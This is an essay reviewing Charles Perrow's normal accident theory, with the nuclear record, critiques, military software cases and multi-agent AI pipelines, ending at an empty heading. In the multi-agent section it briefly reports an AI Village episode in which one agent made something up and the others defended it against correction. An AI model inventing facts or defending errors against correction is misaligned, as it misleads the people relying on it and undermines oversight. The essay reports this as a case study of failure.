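# Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents Theory and Its Application to Advanced AI

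## What is a normal accident?

Normal accident theory is a theory from the sociology of organizations about why some hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999). He argued that in some systems the parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He concluded that such systems will eventually have an accident, however good their staff and equipment. Writers on AI safety have since asked whether AI systems are among them. Perrow came to the idea through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that he was asked that year for a position paper on the accident and quickly decided that something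 other than power, his usual theme, was at work.

### Three Mile Island

The plant had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the radioactive core under high pressure and carried heat to an exchanger, where the heat boiled water in the secondary loop. The steam drove a turbine. The core stayed cool only as long as the secondary loop kept removing heat. On 28 March 1979, four things went wrong within thirteen seconds, according to Perrow's reconstruction, which Dick Piccard retells in a review of *Normal Accidents* (2011) written for a university course.

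The accident at Three Mile Island began when perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary loop. The leak probably caused a false signal, which stopped that loop's two pumps. The turbine shut down and emergency pumps started, as they should have, but closed valves on the emergency lines blocked the water. Maintenance workers had closed the valves two days before, and a repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of the two lamps that could have alerted the operators. The operators checked that the pumps were running, but eight minutes passed before anyone noticed that the valves were closed.

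Meanwhile the reactor shut down automatically. Control rods went into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but fission products keep giving off heat for days, and this heat was no longer being carried away. Pressure in the primary loop rose until a relief valve opened to let some water out. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A lamp on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the lamp registered only the electrical command to close, not the valve's actual position. Over 140 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of radioactive cooling water drained away, about a third of the capacity. As the pressure fell, water around the fuel turned to steam, which carries heat away poorly.

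High-pressure pumps came on to force cold water into the core, but the operators cut them back because the pressurizer was filling with water. The pressurizer is a tank, kept half full of water and half full of steam, that cushions the loop against shocks. If it fills up ("goes solid"), a shock can break pipes, and the operators had been trained to prevent this. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. But steam forming in the core made that level rise while the core was losing water.

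Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, called this operator error, and its training department maintained that operators learned not to cut the injection when the reactor was losing coolant. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow replied that the operators did not know they were in that kind of accident and had to decide whether to cut the injection before they could know. Later events support him. The manufacturer issued new instructions to keep the injection running, but some months later following them proved dangerous at another plant, and they were changed most of the way back to the old ones.

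So many alarms were sounding in the control room that the operators turned some of them off, and the computer printout fell up to an hour and a half behind. One supervisor testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about." About two hours into the accident, a newcomer saw what was wrong. More than half of the core melted, and in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits the newcomer with saving the rest. Piccard describes how people settle on a tentative reading of a situation, find that the first few results fit, and forget that the reading was tentative. The newcomer may have seen the problem only because they had no such reading to give up.

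Perrow notes that operators would easily have handled any one of the four failures on its own. He adds that three of them had happened before, and that engineers had even written warnings about such a sequence. The fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, evidently the lamp.

### System accidents and component failures

Perrow calls an event like this a system accident, or normal accident, and defines it as "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". In a component failure accident, one or more parts also fail, but in a sequence that the designers anticipated. For example, a pump stops and the tank it feeds runs dry. The two types differ in whether anyone foresaw the link between the failures, not in how many failures there were. Perrow allowed in 1981 that a normal accident may start from a single fault, provided it leads to events nobody had imagined. He counts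 design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment among the parts that can fail.

Component failures are far more common than system accidents. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. According to Piccard, Perrow estimated that nine in ten were incidents, in which the damage was confined to a single part or unit, and that the rest were accidents, of which perhaps 5 or 10 percent were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

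In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls an accident "normal" when the system's own makeup leaves it open to such accidents, however rare they are. He explains that "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The word misleads many readers, who take it to mean that the accidents are frequent.

### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make up that liability. Interactive complexity is the capacity of a system's parts to affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Its opposite is linear interaction, which follows a planned and visible sequence. *Accidents, Normal* lists the traits of each:

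| Complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Several parts depend on one thing (common-mode connections) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Separate, single-purpose controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
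| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Parts of a system can also interact simply because they are close together. Perrow's example is an oil tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and flowed along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had intended the cargo to be connected to the engine. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

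Designers often add common-mode connections for efficiency. For example, a chemical plant can save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another. But when the heat exchanger fails, both stages fail, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.

Complexity in this sense is different from sophistication. Building F-16 fighters is intricate work, yet Perrow classes it as linear. An unplanned interaction also doesn't count as complex if everyone can foresee it. For example, a crane operator who has to swing a load over a boiler knows what would happen if the cable snapped. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. Piccard puts the linear share at perhaps 90 percent in a vulnerable system and 99 percent in a safe one.

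Tight coupling is the lack of slack, meaning spare time, resources or alternatives, between one part and the next. Perrow's list for it runs:

| Tight | Loose |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps have a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods will do |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment, people | Slack is available |
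| Buffers and backups exist only by design | Buffers and backups turn up by chance |
| Substitutes are few and planned | Substitutes turn up by chance |

The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled even by the standards of its industry. If the flow of water stopped, its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in competing designs. The manufacturer had a commercial reason for choosing this design, which let the reactor keep running when the turbine tripped. Tight coupling still left some room for improvisation. During the accident, the operators used two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

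In his 1981 article, Perrow treated the two properties as one, describing parts as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'". His 1984 book separates them. This improves the theory considerably, because some systems have one property without the other, and Perrow can now say which systems should be free of normal accidents. He draws a chart with four cells, with interactions on one axis and coupling on the other.

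The theory predicts system accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When it gives way, people may be unable to stop it, but they can understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts often affect one another in surprising ways, but a colleague can fill in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and, on Perrow's chart, loosely coupled. A fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end.

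Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgment. Neither axis has a scale, and careful readers can disagree about the positions. Piccard, for example, uses the assembly line to illustrate *tight* coupling. The axes are also not fully independent. In their critique *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the MIT safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that tight links between parts themselves produce interactive complexity. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow flight lanes put some slack between aircraft.

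### Why testing and safety devices fall short

Dangerous interactions are hard to find in advance because parts can fail in so many combinations. As an illustration (the numbers are not Perrow's), a system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. The accident at Three Mile Island required four failures together. The plant had one or two thousand valves alone, and a thousand valves make some 41 billion sets of four, without counting differences in the order or timing of failures. Perrow called the number of possible multiple-cause accidents "nearly limitless". He noted that the industry trained its operators only on accidents that the design anticipated, which generally had one major cause.

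The count of combinations overstates the problem because most combinations do nothing, and engineers need not go through them one at a time. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder provides lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking, and that a good hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accident. The count also understates the problem because a tester can only combine the parts and connections on the list, and nobody would have thought to list the path from the tanker's cargo to its engine room.

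Perrow argues that the other standard remedy, adding safeguards, can itself cause accidents, because each safeguard is one more part that can fail or interact with everything around it. The clearest case is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. A safety committee had insisted on adding the piece as a precaution, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow classes Fermi as a component failure accident, so it shows that a safeguard can start an accident, but it isn't evidence about surprising interactions. A less dramatic example is the check valve, a flap that stops liquid from flowing backward between two tanks. The liquid may flow the right way for years, and by the time it reverses, debris or corrosion may have jammed the valve.

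Three Mile Island had a backup system for cooling the reactor, but the staff did not dare use it because they expected it to leak. Perrow also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that common-mode failures come from adding complexity to designs. Engineers often add that complexity to prevent such failures.

A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* gives two further reasons why a safeguard that works can still improve safety less than expected. First, designers can build backups only against failures they have thought of. Second, Perrow found that technical fixes in shipping had increased the pressure to produce, because owners used them to gain efficiency and left the social costs unchanged.

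These examples show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not whether they cause more than they prevent, because the accidents that a backup averted leave little trace. Piccard thinks that emergency core cooling probably makes reactors safer on balance. Dulac and colleagues criticize the theory itself because Perrow treats redundancy, the duplication of parts, as if it were the only engineering route to safety. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, fit interlocks, or simplify the design, and several of these measures *reduce* complexity. Their objection seems right as far as it goes. Perrow himself later advised building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest, which is a measure of the same kind.

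### Who should be in charge

Perrow doubted that better organization could make up for what the hardware lacks, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organization. In a tightly coupled system, things happen fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the whole. Operators must therefore follow procedures worked out beforehand, and an operator who departs from them may upset parts of the plant that are out of sight. In a complex system, however, trouble starts with small failures in combinations that no procedure covers. The people nearest the failures have the best chance of understanding them and need the freedom to act on what they see.

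A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs central command and local discretion at the same time. Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to have both. Researchers who study high reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, believe they have seen it done. Perrow found that risky systems tended to be too centralized in practice, partly, he thought, because managers and designers like centralized power. He saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient.

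### Abandon, restrict or redesign

The policy argument for closing a plant needs a further premise, which is that the system has catastrophic potential, meaning it could kill hundreds of people at once or poison large areas of land. Unexpected interactions alone are not enough, since universities have them too and society tolerates them. Perrow also cared especially about who the victims would be. He distinguished operators, users (such as passengers), bystanders, and future generations, and gave the most weight to the last two groups, who have little say in the risk and benefit little from it.

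If an accident is bound to happen eventually and could be catastrophic, trying harder is not enough. Perrow concluded that systems with this risk should be abandoned, scaled back sharply, or redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign costs money. He mentions that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient, and that the American industry had scaled up a small naval reactor past the point of safety.

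Perrow drew a second chart to sort particular technologies by their catastrophic potential and the cost of doing without them. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate but improve chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. The chart's measure of catastrophic potential includes component failures as well as system accidents, so a technology can end up among those to abandon for reasons that have little to do with the theory of normal accidents.

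The theory also doesn't include an accident rate. An "inevitable" accident could happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and a government deciding whether to close an industry would want to know which. Perrow admitted that his weighing of costs was "impressionistic", and the *Columbia* reviewer found his treatment of the economics vague. His estimates of catastrophe were also rough. He expected that the worst chemical plant accidents would normally kill hundreds of bystanders, not thousands, but about half a year after the book came out, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

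## Does the accident record support the theory?

Perrow's theory does not specify an accident rate, but he gave a forecast in his 1981 article on Three Mile Island. He counted at least sixteen earlier serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. He estimated that the plants would run for 400 plant-years in that time (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year), so his forecast was about 0.04 events per plant-year.

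### The forecast and its outcome

Perrow did not list his sixteen events or define the class they belonged to. The nearest official class is the "significant precursor", an event that, by the regulator's calculation, carried at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage to the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists every one since 1969, leaving out Three Mile Island itself because the core there really was damaged. Counting from that list gives:

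| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1969 to the Three Mile Island accident | 36 |
| The five years after the accident (to March 1984) | 12 |
| The five years after the article (July 1981 to June 1986) | 5 |
| July 1986 to mid-2024 | 5 |

The result depends on which of the two overlapping five-year windows is used. If events arrived independently at Perrow's rate, 400 plant-years would bring twelve or fewer about one time in five, but five or fewer only about once in 700. Eleven of the twelve events had already happened when the article came out, so the later window is the fairer test, and the forecast fails it. The forecast was probably even further off than this, because Perrow was predicting as many events again as the industry had ever had, which would mean 36 in the regulator's class.

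The list is an imperfect measure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have overstated some early events, while its early screening rules probably missed others. Many entries do not resemble system accidents, such as an ice storm that cut power to a Wisconsin plant. Others fit Perrow's description very well. At the Hatch plant in Georgia in 1985, water from an air-conditioning vent fell on a control room panel. The water made a relief valve open four times, until the valve stuck, and disabled an emergency cooling system while a second one was out for maintenance.

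Surprising interactions do happen in reactors, but dangerous events of all kinds have become much rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors (roughly, events with at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage) in 2015–2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Only two of them had a chance of 1 in 10,000 or more.

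### Why "inevitable" is hard to refute

A missed forecast counts against a rate, whereas the theory claims only that an accident will come eventually. Suppose each plant has a chance *p* of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident in *n* plant-years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the risk of an accident is *p* = 0.001 per plant-year, the chance of at least one accident is 33 percent over 400 plant-years and 98 percent over 4,000. An industry with that risk has a two in three chance of completing its first 400 plant-years without an accident, but is still almost certain to have one later. However small *p* is, the chance of an accident approaches 100 percent as the number of plant-years, *n*, grows, so no accident-free record can disprove the claim that an accident will happen "sooner or later". Such a record can only limit how large *p* is likely to be. After *n*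 plant-years without an accident, *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which is 0.75 percent a year after 400 plant-years and 0.075 percent after 4,000.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. If 100 plants each started at 0.001 and cut their risk by a tenth every year, the expected number of accidents over the whole future would be one, and the chance of ever having an accident would be about 63 percent. An accident is inevitable only if the risk has a minimum above zero that learning cannot reduce. Perrow thought it did, because "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". The decline in precursors is good evidence that any such minimum is lower than he supposed in 1981, though it cannot show that there is none.

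### The famous disasters

In 1984 Perrow also forecast a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and the reactor at Chernobyl exploded two years later. But he came to deny that Chernobyl was a normal accident, so the successful forecast is not strong evidence for his theory.

Perrow classed almost none of the period's famous disasters as system accidents. *Accidents, Normal* reviews the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and concludes that none was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, and the accidents were "clearly avoidable". In 2012 Perrow added Fukushima, whose owner had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evading regulations and training its workers poorly. He wrote that complexity and coupling had "aided" that disaster but had not caused it. He took a similar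 view of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

Perrow deserves credit for these judgments, since he could easily have claimed every disaster as confirmation. But they leave his theory to explain only Three Mile Island, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and a number of chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents that killed people but were not catastrophes. Most of the accidents that made the public afraid of these technologies were of the preventable kind.

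Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because they need many conditions at once, such as a large volume of poison, the wrong wind, and people living close by with no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as bad, but in each case some other condition was missing. This explanation is plausible, but it applies to component failures as much as to system accidents. Perrow classified Bhopal as a component failure.

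The turn of the year 2000 further tested the theory. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail together. Many did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. *Accidents, Normal* attributes this largely to repairs made beforehand, and says the world is "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

By 2012, Perrow had narrowed his definition of a normal accident to one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but unexpected interactions defeat them anyway. His 1984 definition required only the interactions. The added condition is hard to meet, because investigators can nearly always find someone who did not try hard. Even Three Mile Island, the theory's original case, may not meet it. *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

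### The warnings before Three Mile Island

An earlier incident gives a more specific reason to doubt that Three Mile Island qualifies as a normal accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. The operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water injection, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 percent of full power, and its operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

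Kelley, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, investigated and proposed warning every plant with this equipment against cutting the injection too early. His superior, Dunn, pressed the matter. The memo slowly reached the customer service division, where it sat for months. Eventually a colleague asked the responsible manager, Karrasch, about it at the water cooler. Karrasch replied in passing that it was okay, and the colleague was left wondering which of two problems he meant. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently worked out how the pressurizer could mislead operators into depriving the core of coolant. The regulator had his report by November 1977. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and answered nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had considered these matters.

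Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, call Three Mile Island an exact replica of earlier events in Ohio and Switzerland, and hold that heeding warnings could have prevented many accidents. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized normal accident theory more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). He argued that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to settle which ones, that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it offers policymakers little. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argued that it was not, because management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explained the accident. He added that Perrow had wanted to take the blame off front-line operators, and that the management explanation does this equally well. In the later *Issues in safety science*, he concluded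 that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

Perrow had answered this argument in 1981, twenty years before Hopkins applied it to Three Mile Island. Nuclear plants sent the regulator thousands of event reports, and nobody had a workable system for analyzing them. Most things that go wrong do not matter, so a particular memo stands out only after an accident, when investigators who are sure there must have been a warning keep looking until they find something that will pass for one. Karrasch insisted that communication had not failed and that the memo had simply been a lower priority than the new safety standards his office was handling. Perrow agreed, writing that "only in retrospect had they assigned the wrong priority."

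Hindsight distorts such judgments. *Accidents, Normal* describes how federal safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak, then came back and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. Perrow used the same phrase about Fukushima in 2012. The article also points out that investigators blame whatever conditions they find at the scene, without checking how many plants had the same conditions and no accident. This is a serious problem for Hopkins's alternative, because investigators can find management failures in any large organization.

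But the hindsight defense is weaker for these memos, because two engineers at separate organizations had described the dangerous mistake in advance, one of them after seeing operators make it at a real plant, and Dunn's group kept asking for an answer. Perrow also gives a better defense, that the advice was in dispute. Some of the manufacturer's experts feared that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer and damage the plant.

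An event at Crystal River in Florida in February 1980 suggests that the advice would have helped. A relief valve stuck open there too, and about 70 percent of one set of instruments were dead or inaccurate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the operator "correctly decided" that there was too little information to justify stopping the injection. The pressurizer did fill, and about 43,000 gallons of water spilled inside the containment building, but the core was not damaged.

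Whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident depends on whose failure to anticipate it counts. The operators had no idea what was happening. The manufacturer's engineers had anticipated the most damaging part of the sequence, but not its combination with closed valves on the emergency lines. Perrow's definition refers to designers as well as operators, so the accident meets it only partly at best.

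Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 57 significant precursors on the regulator's list, while the average American plant had fewer than one. Something about that plant's management or design was unusual, and Perrow's theory cannot explain the difference because it treats nuclear plants as a single class.

### High reliability and nuclear weapons

If good management can prevent such accidents, some organizations should have prevented them. In the 1980s a Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked for such organizations on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*, published by La Porte and Paula Consolini in 1991, is one of the main statements of the findings. The organizations the group studied trained constantly, reported small errors promptly and treated each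 error as a symptom of a larger problem.

They also seemed to have a way around Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. They followed the chain of command in routine work, but when something went wrong, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank.

In 1990, Roberts proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the count is in the tens of thousands, the organization qualifies as highly reliable. By the same arithmetic as above, 30,000 opportunities for catastrophe without one put the risk below about 1 in 10,000 per opportunity, which is reassuring only if the opportunities are infrequent. The researchers also picked organizations already known for their safety, so the studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed. Hopkins rejects this theory too, arguing that nobody can identify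 real examples with which to test it.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well normal accidents theory and high reliability theory explained accidents and near misses he had collected from the American nuclear weapons system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and organizations often drew no lesson from an accident or drew a harmful one. Group interests, production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

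Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory, because one would expect the military to take more care with them than with almost anything else. But the record contains no accidental nuclear war, and a defender of high reliability theory could say the near misses show that the safeguards worked, so both sides can explain a near miss. Sagan's account also relies heavily on organizational politics, which Perrow's original theory mostly left out. Hopkins objects that such additions replace the theory instead of extending it. He has a point, because conflicting interests can also make a simple, loosely coupled organization unsafe. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) finds that the core arguments between the two camps have hardly changed over the years.

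### Measuring complexity and coupling

Case studies leave a lot of room for interpretation, so it would help to measure the two properties and compare many plants. Frederick Wolf attempted this in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), and noted that very few studies had tested the theory since 1984. Perrow welcomed an earlier version of the work, by Wolf and Berniker, as support for his theory.

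Wolf's follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covers 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf used the availability of resources as an organizational factor associated with coupling, since a plant with more to spare has more slack. Resource availability was related to the refineries' reliability (*p* = 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in a hundred.

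This result does not fully support the paper's title. A refinery with ample resources can also afford better maintenance, training and managers, so Hopkins would predict the same correlation. To favor Perrow, the data would have to show that complexity and coupling together raise the number of *system* accidents beyond the effect of poor management. Overall reliability depends mostly on component failures, because they are much more common than system accidents.

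Sammarco used computerized systems to test an earlier step in Perrow's argument, that complexity confuses operators. As complexity rose, systems became less predictable and harder to observe and use, and five of 15 measures of a system's internal complexity correlated with these outcomes. This supports Perrow's explanation of why operators become confused, but it does not show how often their confusion leads to an accident.

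### Military software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), argues that both theories start too late. They look at a system once people are operating it, whereas the choices that matter most for safety come when officials order the software and contractors design it. Military software usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which the people who will use a system hardly see it until the design is too expensive to change. Ding traces four cases, three of them accidents that other writers had explained by complexity or by poor training:

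- In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for a display of the rate of change in altitude and lost. Without it, operators had to compare readings and do the sum themselves, in combat.
- In 2003 Patriot air defense batteries in the Iraq War shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked on to a third, whose pilot destroyed the battery. The system's trouble in telling friend from foe had already shown up in training exercises.
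- In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.
- In the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force used software from its Kessel Run unit, which developed it in short rounds with feedback from users. Ding presents this as the contrasting case, in which a better process reduced the risk.

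Ding concedes that parts of this record fit Perrow's theory. The Vincennes computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number to a Navy plane landing far away, so that crew members asking about the airliner got the other plane's altitude. One of the Patriot shootdowns involved "ghost tracks", false missile paths that appeared when several radars followed the same aircraft at close quarters. Both are unplanned interactions of the kind the theory describes. But Ding argues that the Aegis designers should at least have provided an alert when a track number changed, and that ghost tracks played no part in the other two Patriot incidents. Four cases, with only one success among them, cannot establish how much of the risk comes from procurement, but they show that a complex and tightly coupled system can fail for ordinary reasons.

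The clearest example is an illustration Ding uses in addition to the four cases. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Technical specialists understood the fault and had already written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

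The fault at Dhahran was known before the missile struck, and a patch already existed. As with the Davis-Besse memos, the people who knew about the danger and the people exposed to it worked for different organizations. Perrow recognized this problem in 1981. He wrote that a single plant may be tightly coupled while its links to the rest of the industry are loose, and that "loose coupling muffles warnings". He doubted that closer links would help, because everyone would receive more signals than they could handle. At Dhahran, though, the specialists had already picked out the right signal, but they had an inaccurate idea of how soldiers used the machine.

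## Are AI systems complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense?

Perrow classified whole installations, such as a reactor or a dam, whereas an AI model is usually one part of a larger system. The same language model can draft a letter that somebody reads the next morning, or restart a company's servers within seconds. Its position on Perrow's chart therefore depends on both the model and what people connect it to.

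### Early applications of the theory

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) that AI systems meet all of Perrow's conditions. He began with opacity, the difficulty of telling from a model's internals why it produced an output or what it will do next. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from close calls, because people may not know what a close call in such a system looks like. Many AI systems act faster than a supervisor can intervene. The people who build and run them have goals that conflict with safety, such as meeting release deadlines, and competition pushes them to deploy early. Maas thought the danger was greatest in war, where opposing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening.

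Maas made an exception for decisions that human institutions carry out slowly. An algorithm that advises judges on sentencing may be biased, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for people to notice errors. Maas also expected less trouble in fields such as healthcare, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons.

Perrow's idea of complexity concerns the connections between parts, which is not quite the same as opacity. If a model misreads an X-ray and a patient gets the wrong treatment, one part has failed in a foreseeable sequence, even if nobody can explain the misreading. Opacity matters more when the model is one of several parts that affect one another, because the operators then have only indirect information about what is happening.

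Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, took more account of the AI system's surroundings. In their framework, an analyst lists everything the system can affect and scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5. The analyst then estimates whether people could intervene, using four measures: how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the system's state is, how often someone checks it, and how easily they could correct a fault.

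The scores depend on judgment, as do the positions on Perrow's chart. Williams and Yampolskiy use the example of a program that controls a nuclear plant's cooling to show how far judgments can diverge. One analyst might decide that the worst damage would be a lost day of production, because there is a backup. Another might imagine that the backup and the containment building fail too, and conclude that millions of people could be harmed.

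Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added two properties to Perrow's. The first is availability, since almost anyone can obtain a model but few can obtain a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Both make accidents in general more likely, rather than system accidents in particular, because availability creates more opportunities for failure and incompleteness makes a single part more likely to fail.

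On coupling, Bianchi and colleagues conceded that AI models did not yet fit the theory, because "few systems pipe models together". They expected this to change as companies connected models to one another and to other machinery.

### Agents that work together

The concession is now out of date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes companies using AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools. In some products, one agent assigns work to several others across a company's departments. Microsoft sells an agent that responds to faults in cloud infrastructure, and the telephone company Telstra has tried out agents that detect an outage and move important network applications to working hardware.

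AI agents are more tightly coupled than a chatbot, but they don't meet all of Perrow's criteria for tight coupling. An agent whose first method fails can try another, and much office work can wait. Engineers can also save a copy of the system's state and restore it if something goes wrong. Coupling becomes tight when agents act faster than anyone can check and are allowed to take irreversible actions.

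Reid and colleagues illustrate complexity with an invented example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request without naming a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveler, like most, is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class flight from the wrong city. The mistake resulted from combining an accurate message with an assumption that was usually right. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination of this sort.

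Agents can also come to accept one another's mistakes as fact. Reid and colleagues report that this happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. One agent made something up, and the others came to treat it as established and defended it against correction. This is a single case from an experiment, but it is closer to Perrow's idea of complexity than an error that simply passes from one agent to the next in sequence.

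### How errors pass down a chain

Many failures of agents *are* simply errors moving down a line. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each of which succeeds 98 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one, the chance that all twenty succeed is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

One run in three fails, although each step looks reliable. Perrow would call this a linear failure, because anyone who knows the success rate of the steps can predict it. Making each step more reliable is also enough to fix it. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, 98 percent of runs succeed.

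In practice, later steps do repair some errors. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions. A "planner" proposed an answer, an "executor" worked through the question with that answer in view, and a "critic" reviewed the result. Barrak filled these roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight different arrangements, which makes 5,384 runs. The paper's tables give approximately these totals:

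| Test | Runs | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (school and entrance exams) | 2,104 | 377 | 228 | 40% |
| PythonIO (programming) | 1,016 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 2,264 | 478 | 436 | 9% |

Reid and colleagues cite this study as showing that later agents corrected "only a small fraction" of earlier errors. That description is fair for the logic questions but too pessimistic overall, because at least 209 of the planners' 901 errors, or 23 percent, ended in a correct answer. Barrak's own repair rates, about 1 to 10 percent, look lower because they are shares of all the exam questions, including those the earlier model had answered correctly.

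Barrak also reports that a structured handoff, in which each model passes on its answer in a fixed format, raised one chain's accuracy on the programming test from 61 to 98 percent. He credits the handoff with stopping errors from cascading. But all three models in that chain were Claude, and Claude as planner was wrong only 4 percent of the time, before any handoff had taken place. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the first step, perhaps from the way answers were requested in the new format.

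### Shared blind spots

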